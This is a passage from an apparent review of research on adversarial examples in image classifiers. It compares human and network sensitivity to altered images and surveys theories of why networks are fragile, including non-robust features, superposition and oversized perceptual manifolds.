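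*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect in an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The adversarial images raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down control. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was 0.66, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect. But part of the effect may have come from changes that covered important details. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still got 13.5% of the adversarial images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

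Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people with more time mostly resist these images. The brain has many feedback connections, which the networks lacked, and these may correct the first impression. Alternatively, people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to different images, which attacks designed on networks without feedback don't produce.

### Unhurried viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, with no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of a picture side by side. For example, one copy of a picture of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and more like a truck in others.

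With changes of at most 2/255, people chose the copy that the networks favoured 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The effect size was 0.18. A network not used to design the images chose the same copy 85.3% of the time. People's bias grew with larger changes and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across sizes from 2/255 to 16/255. Their answers to the same pair depended on which question they were answering, so they weren't simply choosing the sharper or less distorted copy.

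These results are good evidence that people are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns as networks, but those patterns rarely decide a person's answer as they do a network's. The experiment was designed to detect a very weak influence, since neither answer conflicted with what the picture showed. Even so, the smallest changes altered only about one choice in fifty. When people had to classify single images, they made few errors even with changes of 16/255.

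Images designed with a self-attention network, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly, tended to influence people more than those designed with a convolutional network. The self-attention network had a slightly higher shape bias, and its changes followed the edges of objects more closely.

### Guessing the machine's label

A different approach is to ask people to guess a network's answer. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, did this in eight experiments, most with about 200 people. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. For example, AlexNet classified a golden blob as a bagel.

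When people had to choose between AlexNet's label for an adversarial image and a label taken at random from another image, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people agreed with AlexNet more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to networks' mistakes than most researchers had assumed.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much less agreement between people and the network than the 88% suggests. That figure is the share of people who did better than chance, not the share of images on which they agreed with the network. With 48 images and 48 labels, two matches were enough to count as better than chance, and a group guessing at random would have scored about 45% by the same method. On average, people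 matched the network on only 10% of the images. This is well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the network on half the images.

Dujmović and colleagues also suspected that people were using superficial features to rule out unlikely labels. One pattern that the network called a volcano contained a glowing orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the other labels are random, so they replaced the random labels with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", objects that can also have such a curve. Across ten images, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% of the time with these closer ones, compared with 25% expected by chance. The network had been more than 99% confident in its label when choosing from all 1,000 categories.

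How often people agreed with the network also depended on the images. When Dujmović and colleagues generated new patterns that looked like television static, people matched the network's labels no more often than chance. For another set of patterns, which at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, people matched the labels slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were close.

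Zhou and Firestone showed in their experiments that some fooling images contain visible features of the category the network chose. They also distinguish between looking like something and actually appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier has to give its best label in either case. That may explain some of the "bagel" and "volcano" labels, but it can't explain confident labels for static in which people see nothing.

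Zhou and Firestone suggested that people may miss other adversarial patterns simply because their eyes are not sharp enough. Dujmović and colleagues replied that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, and people can easily see those changes.

### Neurons in a monkey's brain

A person's final answer doesn't show how sensitive the earlier stages of vision are. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, measured this sensitivity in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They recorded the activity of small groups of neurons through implanted electrodes.

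They needed a substitute for gradients, so they fitted an adversarially trained network to predict the neurons' responses. They attacked this model, showed the altered pictures to the monkey, and used the new recordings to improve the model. They repeated the cycle over six days. For each recording site, they calculated

s(ε) = mean over images x of [ max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ] / σ,

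where r is the site's response and σ is how much that response normally varies between pictures. Here ‖δ‖ measures the overall change, as in randomised smoothing, with brightness running from 0 to 1. On this scale, turning one black pixel white counts as 1.73.

The monkey's 21 neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks, and this comparison understated the sensitivity of the monkey's neurons because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model. As the model improved between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest changes (ε = 1) grew 2.7-fold. People could tell pictures with changes this small from the originals only 51% of the time.

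Larger changes made sites respond more strongly to their least preferred category than to their preferred one. One site, for example, responded weakly to dogs until Guo and colleagues altered the dog pictures. At ε = 10, altered pictures from sites' least preferred categories produced an average of 310 nerve impulses per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from their preferred categories. Yet the altered pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) later extended this kind of control to populations of neurons.

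Guo and colleagues recorded neurons but did not have the monkey judge the images, so these results don't show that it mistook a dog for anything else. The results suggest either that recognition is less robust than it seems, or that the brain corrects the neurons' errors by combining many neurons or at a later stage.

### Images that change what people see

Pictures altered using adversarially trained networks also influenced people much more than pictures altered using ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered pictures using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

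Changes designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect. When changes were designed with a robust network and had a size of 30 on the scale Guo and colleagues used, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Random changes of the same size hardly affect recognition, and blending in part of a photograph from the target category didn't work either. Viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a similar robust network.

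Gaziv and colleagues call these changes "wormholes", short routes from one human category to a very different one. But it's doubtful that the pictures fooled anyone. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the image, is about 20/255 per pixel value, five times the usual ImageNet budget. Guo and colleagues note that budgets above 20 are large enough for an attacker to paste in an object from another category. If people with plenty of time would also call an altered dog a bird, the picture has become at least partly a picture of a bird. Bartoldson and colleagues met the same problem with the CIFAR-10 images they judged invalid.

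To mislead a robust network, unlike an ordinary one, an attacker has to make changes that mean something to people. This could mean that robust networks have nearly human concepts, but we would also expect it if they shared only some of the features people use.

### Model metamers

An adversarial example tests whether a network distinguishes images that people treat alike. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested the reverse, whether people can recognise images that a network treats as equivalent to natural ones. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activity as a natural input at a chosen layer of a network.

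Each image started as random noise, and gradient descent adjusted its pixels until the activity at a chosen layer of the network matched the activity for, say, a photograph of a cat. All later layers then match too, so the network labels the new image "cat". People saw the image and chose one of 16 categories. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when recognising a cat, people should choose "cat".

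Metamers matched at early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them, but those matched at late layers often looked like noise, and people's answers were close to chance. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, and with networks trained without labels. Networks trained to recognise spoken words had the same problem, with metamers that sounded like noise. Training on stylised images, which raises shape bias, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

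Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as natural images. However, among 25 adversarially trained networks, a network's robustness was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were (the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant).

Other networks usually failed to recognise the same metamers that people failed to recognise. Much of what each network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network, rather than shared by all artificial networks but not by people. So testing a network on images designed for a different one can miss its worst failures.

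### Controversial stimuli

A controversial stimulus is an image built so that two models confidently give it different labels. If people agree on a label, at least one of the models must disagree with them. In 2020 Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte made such images from small pictures of digits and objects. People tended to agree with a robust network over an ordinary one, but when both networks were robust, the images were often unrecognisable. A strange label for a meaningless image is weak evidence about a network's concept of a cat, since the network was trained only to tell objects apart.

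Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* by using BigGAN, an image generator whose pictures contain object-like forms. They tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks and two transformers.

For each image, they picked two classifiers, f and g, and gave each a different target from a list of eight categories, which included lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. A search program then adjusted the generator's inputs to find an image x that minimised

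−ln f(A | x) − ln g(B | x),

where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to its target A, and g(B | x) is the probability that g gives to its target B. If f is 99% sure of "lion" and g is 99% sure of "race car", the total is 0.02. If g is only 50% sure, it is 0.70. The program tried 22 candidates at a time, kept adjusting its guesses towards the better ones, and stopped after at most 500 rounds.

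Reznik and colleagues combined six pairs of classifiers with 56 ways to assign the targets and kept the three most controversial images for each combination, 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 of them with no time limit, so every image had ten answers. They chose between the two target categories and reported how sure they were, without knowing that the labels came from networks.

| Prediction of a participant's answer | Images | Correct |
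|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Those built to split it from another classifier | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Those built to split two other classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
| Another individual participant, on average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

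Guessing by participants does not explain the result in the first row. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the targeted classifiers still matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the figures were 48.0% to 52.6%. An analysis that accounted for the confidence of both people and classifiers found a weak positive match for the two convolutional networks and no statistically significant match for the two transformers.

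Part of the first row follows from the design. The two classifiers always disagree, so every human answer that matches one contradicts the other, and the four scores had to average about 50%. Individual scores could still have been far from 50%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose answers followed one classifier's preferences, with enough randomness to reproduce the real level of disagreement among participants. That classifier matched the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on the images targeting it. So if any of the four classifiers had shared people's category boundaries, the experiment would have shown it.

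The search selected images on which at least one classifier had to be wrong by human standards, so the scores near 50% don't mean that robust classifiers do no better than chance at recognising lions in general. The results show that such images exist for every pair of classifiers and every combination of the eight categories, and that people often find them easy to classify.

The 17 further classifiers are a better test of how far the mismatch extends, because none of them had helped to make or select the images. On average they matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, which was 14 points below the agreement between individual participants (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0 points). The best classifier matched people's answers 73.2% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not match people significantly better, which fits what Feather and colleagues found with metamers.

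This seems hard to reconcile with Gaziv and colleagues' success in using robust networks to steer people's answers. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training photographs. Further away, the training doesn't determine where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should be. A robust network can therefore share many human sensitivities near ordinary photographs and still have very different boundaries from people's elsewhere.

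All 21 classifiers were ImageNet models built to resist small changes to each pixel value. Reznik and colleagues did not test large general-purpose models, or classifiers built from image generators, which had made comparatively human-like errors in earlier experiments.

### The search that nobody can run on a person

The main objection to all these comparisons is that researchers can attack a network directly, by calculating its gradients or trying thousands of images on it, but can't do the same to a person. A full search by Reznik and colleagues tested up to 11,000 candidates to make one image. A person judging one picture every six seconds would need about 18 hours to get through them. So almost every attack on people has used images designed on something other than a person, and people may have weaknesses that those images don't reach. Reznik and colleagues accept that they can't rule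 this out.

Two of the experiments make the objection more plausible. The monkey's neurons appeared more sensitive each time Guo and colleagues improved their model of them. People seemed almost immune to small image changes found using ordinary networks, but much less immune to those found using robust networks. Early estimates of human robustness may therefore have been too high because the attacks were weak, as was the case for many defended networks.

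The 17 further classifiers provide a partial answer, since the search had not targeted them or the participants. But the comparison is not entirely even, because attacks often carry over from one network to another. Images that split four robust classifiers may also be unusually hard for 17 similar ones, while nobody selected images to split the participants. If someone could build images that made two particular people disagree, those two would necessarily match each other less often on them too.

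Feather and colleagues accept that each person might have hidden blind spots like those of individual networks, but note that changes to training and design greatly reduced the networks' blind spots. Such flaws are therefore not inevitable in recognition, and people need not have them to the same degree. This makes extensive human blind spots less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Some researchers have begun to probe human perception more directly. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated pictures near the boundaries between a network's categories, where people are likely to disagree about what they see, and then fitted a network to each person using a limited number of their answers. An attacker could in principle use such a network as a stand-in for that person, as Guo and colleagues used one for the monkey's neurons. *MAME* uses people's responses to guide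 the search for altered images that they perceive as equivalent. Both methods have far fewer answers to work with than a program can collect from a network.

The objection is a good reason not to claim that human vision is robust in the worst case. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the evidence that networks' concepts differ from people's. Undiscovered flaws in human vision would not make a noise-like metamer look like a cat, or explain why a robust classifier confidently labels an image a race car when ten out of ten people see a lion.

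## Theories of why adversarial examples exist

People and networks can both recognise the cat in an ordinary photograph, but people seem to resist most of the small changes that fool networks. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this fragility, and none is generally accepted. More than one may be right, since a network can have several weaknesses and an attacker will use whichever needs the smallest change. Which explanations are right affects whether larger networks, more data or a new training objective would solve the problem.

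### Thousands of small effects

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that networks are fragile because they are too close to linear. On this theory, a label's score rises or falls at a nearly constant rate as an image changes, at least for small changes. The effects of small changes to many pixels then add up, as in the earlier arithmetic, so images with more pixels should be easier to attack.

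The gradient-sign step was partly a test of this theory. It uses only the slope at the original image, so it should usually fail if the slope changes a short distance away. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Later evidence counts against a strict version of the theory. Many networks divide the space of possible images into small regions and are exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find every border that a straight line between two images crosses. An image and its adversarial version turned out to lie in different regions, whereas the strict theory requires them to lie in the same one. There were also significantly more borders in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Attacks that take several steps succeed more often than single-step ones,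 which would not happen if the slope stayed the same. But a network can be roughly linear despite many small changes in slope, so this evidence doesn't rule out a looser version of the theory.

Even the looser version doesn't explain why adversarially trained networks are so much more robust than ordinary ones. Both process the same number of pixels with the same kinds of units, so the weights must matter too. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the boundary between two categories can tilt along directions in which the training images hardly vary, until it passes very close to those images. Straightening the boundary would barely change the loss on the training images, so ordinary training may leave it tilted.

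### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are fragile because they have learned something true about the data. A feature, in their sense, is any number that a program can compute from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the mean of

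y · f(x)

is above zero, which means that f tends to be higher for one category than for the other. It is robust if the mean stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Some features may be useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label, so networks learn these features along with ears and tails, and attackers can reverse them with changes that people hardly see.

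To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They chose a new label for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label, and recorded the new label as correct. A picture of a dog might then be labelled "cat". They chose the new labels at random in one version, and in the other they gave every image in a category the same new label, so that all dogs, for instance, were labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

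| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Images altered towards random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Images altered towards a fixed label for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. A network that learned from the visible content of the fixed-label images would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost nothing right. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks could only have reached 43.7% by learning from the nearly invisible alterations, so those alterations must contain patterns that help identify cats in ordinary photographs.

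Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove such patterns from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. A new network that learned from the adjusted images by ordinary training was fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to guide the adjustments instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The choice of training data can therefore make a network robust or fragile even if the training method stays the same.

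The theory also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-label images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

### Replies to the mislabelled-image experiment

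The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each rebuilt the experiment and got the same kind of result.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the networks had learned from faint traces of visible features. A dog altered towards "cat" may look very slightly more like a cat to a person, and in the random-label set nothing else visible predicts the label. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random-label set, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so some visible information had leaked into that set. After training on the fixed-label set, it classified only 6.8% correctly, which is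 worse than guessing. The fixed-label result is therefore the better evidence for hidden features.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unaltered images with wrong labels. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it misclassified. A new network trained on only those images, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels contain information about what the first network had learned, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this.

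The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran designed alterations that fooled one network while ten similar networks still gave the right answer. These alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled new networks 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with these images (using different attack settings from the original), the resulting network classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack. So some adversarial examples contain nothing useful about the categories.

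Nakkiran also trained a fragile network on a task with no hidden features. The network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 (black) to +1 (white), and a simple rule could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But once the network had memorised almost all of its 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones, changes of 0.01 made it misclassify nearly every test image. Stopping the training early produced a robust classifier.

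In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had meant to claim only that standard attacks exploit useful features, not that every adversarial example does. Because standard attacks exploit those features, they said, removing the flaws that Nakkiran found would not make networks robust. They also pointed out that Wallace's explanation can't account for Nakkiran's result, because a new network learned almost nothing correct from Nakkiran's images even though their labels also came from a trained network. Both replies seem right, which would make hidden features one cause of fragility but not the only one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit useful features from those that exploit the blind spots of one particular set of weights, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

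It is still unclear what the hidden features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

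### Limits from geometry, data and accuracy

Some theories imply that a degree of fragility is unavoidable. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved for a simple artificial dataset that any model's error rate limits the average distance from a data point to the nearest error.

Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions illustrate the idea. Suppose a model is wrong about a share μ of them. Whatever the arrangement of the errors, the average distance from a random point to the nearest one is at most about

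Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With an error rate of 0.1% and the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture, this is 3.1 / 388, or 0.008. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart, so a typical point is over 170 times closer to an error than to another random point. To double the distance to the nearest error, the model would have to cut its error rate to about three in ten billion.

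Photographs, however, occupy a small part of the space of possible images rather than being spread evenly over a sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that many directions therefore lead away from the photographs, and an attacker may find errors in any of them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that higher-dimensional inputs make networks easier to attack, including when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. But geometry alone can't explain how fragile ordinary networks are. Adversarially trained networks make more errors on unaltered images, yet an attacker has to change an image more to cause an error, so ordinary networks must be much more fragile than any such limit requires.

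Robustness may also need more data than accuracy does. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reviews a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, in a simple statistical model, the extra examples needed for robustness grow with the square root of the number of input values. That square root is about 55 for CIFAR-10, but the proof concerns artificial data and does not establish how many photographs a real network needs. The result is consistent with the history of defences, since larger training sets brought much of the progress after 2018.

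A third possible limit is that the most accurate classifier may have to be fragile, as *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) argued. Suppose, as an invented example, that visible ears distinguish cats from dogs 95% of the time and that no small change can alter them. There are also 10,000 faint cues, each of which averages +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs but varies independently by about 1. Each cue is nearly useless alone, but their average varies by only about 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every faint cue by 0.06 toward the other animal reverses the average and makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the ears is less accurate on ordinary images but stays 95% accurate under attack.

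Ilyas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their own mathematical model. But they also describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one. Only adversarial training finds the robust one. Robust image models may therefore lose accuracy because of a real limit of the task or because of a defect in current methods, and these theories don't determine which.

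### Superposition

Another theory is that adversarial examples result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The network represents each feature as a direction in the space of neuron activity. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. Any further features have to overlap with existing ones, so activating one feature also slightly activates others.

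This does little harm on ordinary images, because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If the feature for "cat" overlaps with 1,000 others by 0.05 each, raising each of those by only 0.02 raises the reading for "cat" by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1. The change would look like noise to a person, since the 1,000 features may have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat".

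Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, can explain adversarial examples. They trained very small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was present less often, the networks represented more features and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features overlapped twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

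Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so they looked for indirect signs of it in ResNet18, a common image classifier. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features. It made smaller errors on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 than on the ordinary one, which suggests that the adversarially trained versions had less superposition. In one late layer, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition caused the fragility.

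Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more exact predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress several groups of numbers into a few dimensions and then identify the group with the largest total. From the overlaps between a trained network's features, they calculated the most damaging change to the input and compared it with the change found by a standard attack. The similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0. When the network had enough dimensions to keep the groups separate, 1,000 attempts at each size of change produced no adversarial examples. Attacks designed for one network also worked on others 5% of the time when each network had arranged its features differently, and 98% of the time when the training data had forced them into the same arrangement.

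They then inserted a narrow layer into image classifiers. An attack that makes a network call a truck a car also changes its scores for other labels, such as "horse" and "ship", and the theory predicts these side effects from the overlaps between labels. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each category. The network with the two-dimensional layer was only 59% accurate. The theory therefore works best for networks with unusually few dimensions, at least in the final layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, real networks may also have less superposition than the theory requires.

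Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to how it relates to the label in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends instead on superposition, the overlap in how a network stores its features. The same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another that stores it with more overlap.

### Oversized perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues proposed the newest of these theories in March 2026. A network's perceptual manifold for a concept is the set of all inputs that it confidently assigns to that concept. For a label c, this is every image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, for which

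p(c | x) > 0.9.

One theory is that the manifold for "cat" extends in so many directions that every other image, including any photograph of a dog, lies close to it.

Nobody can list every image in such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues took samples. Each sample starts as noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the probability of "cat", trims any value that leaves the allowed range, and stops when the probability passes 0.9.

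To estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, they used the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts by which the samples vary along each of D perpendicular directions, it is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

For images with only three pixel values, the ratio is 9/3, or 3, if the samples vary equally in all three directions, with λ = (1, 1, 1). If they vary in only one direction, it is 1. With λ = (8, 1, 1), the samples vary in all three directions but mostly along one, so the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5.

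| Set of images | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one category | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Manifold of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Manifold of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Natural ImageNet images of one category | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Manifold of an ordinary ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

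Another estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the ordinary network. CLIP, a model trained with image captions, had manifolds of over 135,000 dimensions on full-sized images. The number of dimensions was about the same for phrases like "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters, and all the samples looked like noise.

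A simplified model shows how dimension could affect distance. Suppose the manifold is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that extends in d of the D directions. The average squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds 1/6. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small, roughly the same as between two random images, to about 50 when the ellipsoid extends in every direction. That is still a distance of about 7, while an attacker who changes every pixel value by the usual 8/255 moves the image by only 1.7. The model shows that extra dimensions can bring a manifold much closer, but not that they bring it within an attacker's reach.

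The theory predicts that robust networks should have manifolds that are lower-dimensional and further from other images. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions in 18 CIFAR-10 networks. As robust accuracy rose, dimension clearly fell, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. The squared distance from random noise was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern, as did results from a smaller group of ImageNet networks.

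Nearly all the samples looked like noise, but a few from robust networks were recognisable. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively. A network with 60% robust accuracy produced a recognisable dog and horse, from manifolds with ratios of about 300. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, no ratio was below about 1,400 and no sample was recognisable.

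### Whether high dimension causes fragility

The correlation across networks doesn't show that high dimension makes them fragile. Adversarial training could produce both robustness and low dimension, much as it reduced superposition in Gorton and Lewis's experiments. A better test would reduce the dimension directly, without training on attacked images, and measure whether robustness improves. Salvatore and colleagues did not try this.

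The sampling method may also produce part of the result. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is about 3,072. A tiny change is enough to make an ordinary network label noise "cat", so the samples stay almost as varied as the noise they started from. A high ratio therefore mostly reflects how easy the network is to fool. If the samples had started as plain single-colour images, which vary only in their amounts of red, green and blue, small changes would have left the ratio close to 3.

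The confidence threshold is another problem. Ordinary networks often give the right label a probability of 95% or more, whereas robust networks typically give it 60% to 70%, even on test images they classify correctly. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore much stricter for robust networks, and probably excludes many real photographs of cats from their "cat" manifolds. This may partly explain why those manifolds have a lower dimension.

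The comparison with people is even weaker. Salvatore and colleagues used natural photographs as a substitute for the set of images people would confidently call cats, which they didn't measure. People also accept cartoons, sketches and a cat surrounded by television static. They would still call a clear photograph a cat after a faint change to any of its 3,072 values, so the human set extends at least slightly in every direction too. Its participation ratio could be much higher than 10, depending on which images a researcher includes.

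Salvatore and colleagues call the difference "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, but they measured dimension, not volume. A cube that covers half the brightness range in each of 3,072 directions has all 3,072 dimensions, yet it occupies only one part in 2^3072 of the space. The ten CIFAR-10 manifolds can't all fill most of the space, since no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two labels. The manifolds could still pass close to nearly every image, as the errors on the sphere did.

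Ordinary networks still confidently apply the label "cat" to huge numbers of noise-like images that no person would accept, as the experiments with metamers also found, so none of this shows that they have learned the human concept of a cat. The recognisable horses and dogs suggest that low dimension and human-like concepts sometimes go together. However, low dimension may not be enough to produce human-like concepts, since Reznik and colleagues found that more robust classifiers did not match people significantly better on controversial images.

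### Larger networks, more data or a new objective

Larger networks would help most if superposition is the main cause, because they have room to store features with less overlap, though ordinary training might fill that room with more features. Gorton and Lewis think a network would have to give up some capacity to become robust, so a robust network would need to be larger to do the same work. If near-linearity is the cause, a larger network has no obvious advantage, and images with more pixels make the problem worse. If the geometric limit is the cause, larger networks can help only by making fewer errors, and on the sphere even a huge reduction in errors moves the nearest error only slightly farther away.

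Adding more ordinary photographs would not remove the hidden features that Ilyas and colleagues found, because those features would predict the new photographs' labels too. Researchers would have to change the images so that the features no longer predicted the labels. But Schmidt and colleagues' result suggests that more ordinary data can help a network already being trained for robustness. The kind of fragility in Nakkiran's black and white images is easier to fix, by correcting the labels or stopping training sooner.

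Most of the theories suggest that training needs a new objective, because ordinary training doesn't favour whiskers over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that people will have to build their own preferences about features into training. Adversarial training does this in a limited way, by making features useless if a small change can reverse them. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, a new objective would also have to stop networks from giving confident answers to images far from any photograph, which adversarial training does little to prevent.

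The evidence so far supports changing the training objective before scaling up. CLIP's very large training set did not make it robust to adversarial examples, but larger datasets have helped networks that were also trained on such examples.

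## Experiments that optimise against a learned concept

Even without an attacker, a search can accidentally find a network's mistakes, for example when a program looks for the image that a classifier scores highest as a lion. Developers routinely run searches like this when they train language models to write answers that another network scores highly.

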